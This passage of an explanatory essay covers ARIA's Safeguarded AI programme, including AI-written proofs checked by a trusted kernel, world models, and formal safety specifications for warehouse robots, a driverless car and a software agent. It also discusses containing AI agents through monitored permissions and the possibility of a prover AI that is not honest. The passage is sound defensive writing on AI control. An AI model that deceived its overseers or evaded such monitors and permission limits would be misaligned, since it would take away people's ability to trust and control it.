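| Route to lower AI risk | Agreement to deploy AI through gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand attacks and failures |

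The programme cut its machine-learning part first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected AI companies to produce many of the capabilities he needed without his funding, and thought the programme would probably have selected none of the applicants.

The agency then dropped its second call for physical applications. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from the public, and this made better cyber defence more urgent. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

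These reasons do not include physical environments proving too hard to specify, and under its new thesis the programme still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. But much of what engineers verify in cybersecurity is already symbolic, so the programme's first demonstrations will provide little evidence about whether Dickson is right about the physical world.

The results so far are mostly preparatory. One team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising applications. ARIA says the team is working with industrial partners, but reports no verified system in use. The University of Oxford (2025) announced another project, in which researchers plan to use the model checker PRISM to give quantitative guarantees for AI that handles business processes. Eight newer projects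 share £22 million to work on security, including the containment of AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

### AI-written proofs

Ammann argues that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it, and that agents could close this gap by also writing proofs. The thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line software toolkit, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Because that test involved writing programs, the work on unsolvable planning problems, where Claude wrote a large part of the formalisation, is more direct evidence about proofs.

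An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified software can withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board. But as systems grew, the human effort needed for the proofs grew too fast. It is still unclear whether AI can change this for production software. *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the cybersecurity call, describes this as a hypothesis to test. The call offers £2.5 to £3.5 million per team.

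Progress on proofs in particular is reasonable to expect. A small program such as Isabelle's kernel checks them, so the AI that writes them needn't be reliable or even honest. The check also provides a dependable signal for training an AI to find proofs, because a proof must cover every case and can't succeed by passing a few tests. Dalrymple and colleagues add that such an AI could be trained only on mathematics and computer science, which would limit the harm it could do.

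World models have no equivalent of that trusted program, because logic can show that a model is consistent, but only measurement can show how often people step into the shared cell. An AI that writes models also has to know about the world, so the argument for a narrowly trained prover doesn't apply to it. Dickson expects AI to help much less with modelling than with proofs, at least until AI systems surpass human experts, which he thinks would be too late. His forecast about timing may prove too pessimistic, given how fast AI has improved, but modelling will still require observations.

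How much time AI can save depends on which tasks take the most time now. In Rozier's first air traffic example, preparation took most of the time, so instant checking would have saved at most about 9% of the total. If writing proofs by hand takes 80% of the work on a project, having AI do all of it would cut the work to a fifth, and nearly all the remaining work would be on models and requirements.

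If proofs take less work, specifications should still become somewhat easier to get right. Engineers could change a requirement and see within minutes which designs now fail, or check it against a hundred designs with deliberate faults. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases in which two versions disagree. But someone has to judge those cases, and language models often translate requirements into syntactically valid formulas with the wrong meaning. If agents produce formulas faster than people can review them, unnoticed mistakes could increase along with the number of proofs.

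Ammann accepts that as proofs scale up, trust will shift to the specifications and assumptions, and funds tools to help people audit them. The thesis also acknowledges Dickson's point that a user needs reason to believe a proof concerns the system in question. It does not settle how reliable future AI systems will be, which affects how much of this work people can safely hand over to them.

### A warehouse, a road and a software agent

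Three hypothetical systems show how the task changes with the environment:

| | Robots in a fenced warehouse | Driverless car on a public road | General-purpose software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Positions, loads and charge of known machines | Positions and speeds of road users, some of them hidden | Every file, account and outside system the agent might affect |
| Actions | Move, lift, stop | Steer, brake, accelerate | Any command or message it can write |
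| Observations | Readings from known sensors | Partial and noisy sensor data | Text and tool replies, some written by strangers |
| Transition function | Measured behaviour of the machines | Vehicle physics, plus assumptions about people | Known for some tools, unknown for most people and outside systems |
| Goals | Deliver an item by a set time | Arrive while obeying ranked rules | Whatever a user asks for |
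| Fallback | Stop every robot | Move to a safe place | Block the next action, though earlier ones may be irreversible |

The warehouse suits the criteria that the first ARIA thesis set for early applications. Experts should already understand the process, it should be predictable in principle, and the difficulty should come mainly from the number of moving parts. Twenty robots on 1,000 cells have about $8\times10^{59}$ possible arrangements, but engineers don't need to list them. They can require each robot to reserve a cell before entering and keep the reservation until it has left. Let $r(c)$ be the robot that holds cell $c$, and $p_i$ the position of robot $i$. The software has to maintain

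$$\Box\,\forall i:\ r(p_i)=i$$

Since $r$ gives each cell only one holder, two robots can never occupy the same cell. The proof assumes that the robots know their positions and that the fence keeps people out. A sensor on the gate can monitor the second assumption, and stopping the robots is usually safe.

On a public road, engineers can state the physics and the main goals, but safety depends much more on assumptions about other people. An oncoming car can cross the centre line faster than anyone could react, so a driverless car required to be safe against every possible manoeuvre could never use a two-way road. Its world model must assume that other drivers mostly keep to their lanes. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a ranked set of rules for specified scenarios and a smaller set of safety rules for everything else, with a backup system whose assumptions are weaker. Engineers can require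 the car to avoid collisions without formally defining how a pedestrian looks to its cameras. The resulting safety proof would hold only while other road users behaved as assumed.

Some software tasks are easier to specify than either. If an agent translates a program into another language, its main requirement is

$$\forall x\in\mathrm{Pre}:\ \mathrm{new}(x)=\mathrm{old}(x)$$

where $\mathrm{Pre}$ is the set of permitted inputs. A general-purpose agent is hard to specify because nobody knows in advance which task it will get or what its actions will affect. In the debate over Dickson's objections, an advocate of verified code gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the world model would need the code of every system the program might reach. Forbidding the program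 to affect anything would also rule it out, but would make the program useless.

A general prohibition on harm is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a definition in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a value below some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose an agent cancels a flight, leaving the traveller with an outcome worth 0.3. If the default is 0.6 and keeping the booking would have given 0.7, the cancellation counts as harm. Applying this definition requires someone to supply those values for every person and situation, along with a model of what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues describe putting it into practice as, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

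Engineers can specify permissions much more easily. They can list the files an agent may change, cap what it may spend, and require a person's approval before it sends anything outside the organisation. These rules refer to events that a monitor can detect, so a program can enforce them without predicting the consequences of those events. If an agent may edit only one folder and has no network connection, its effects are confined to that folder until someone takes the edited files out and uses them.
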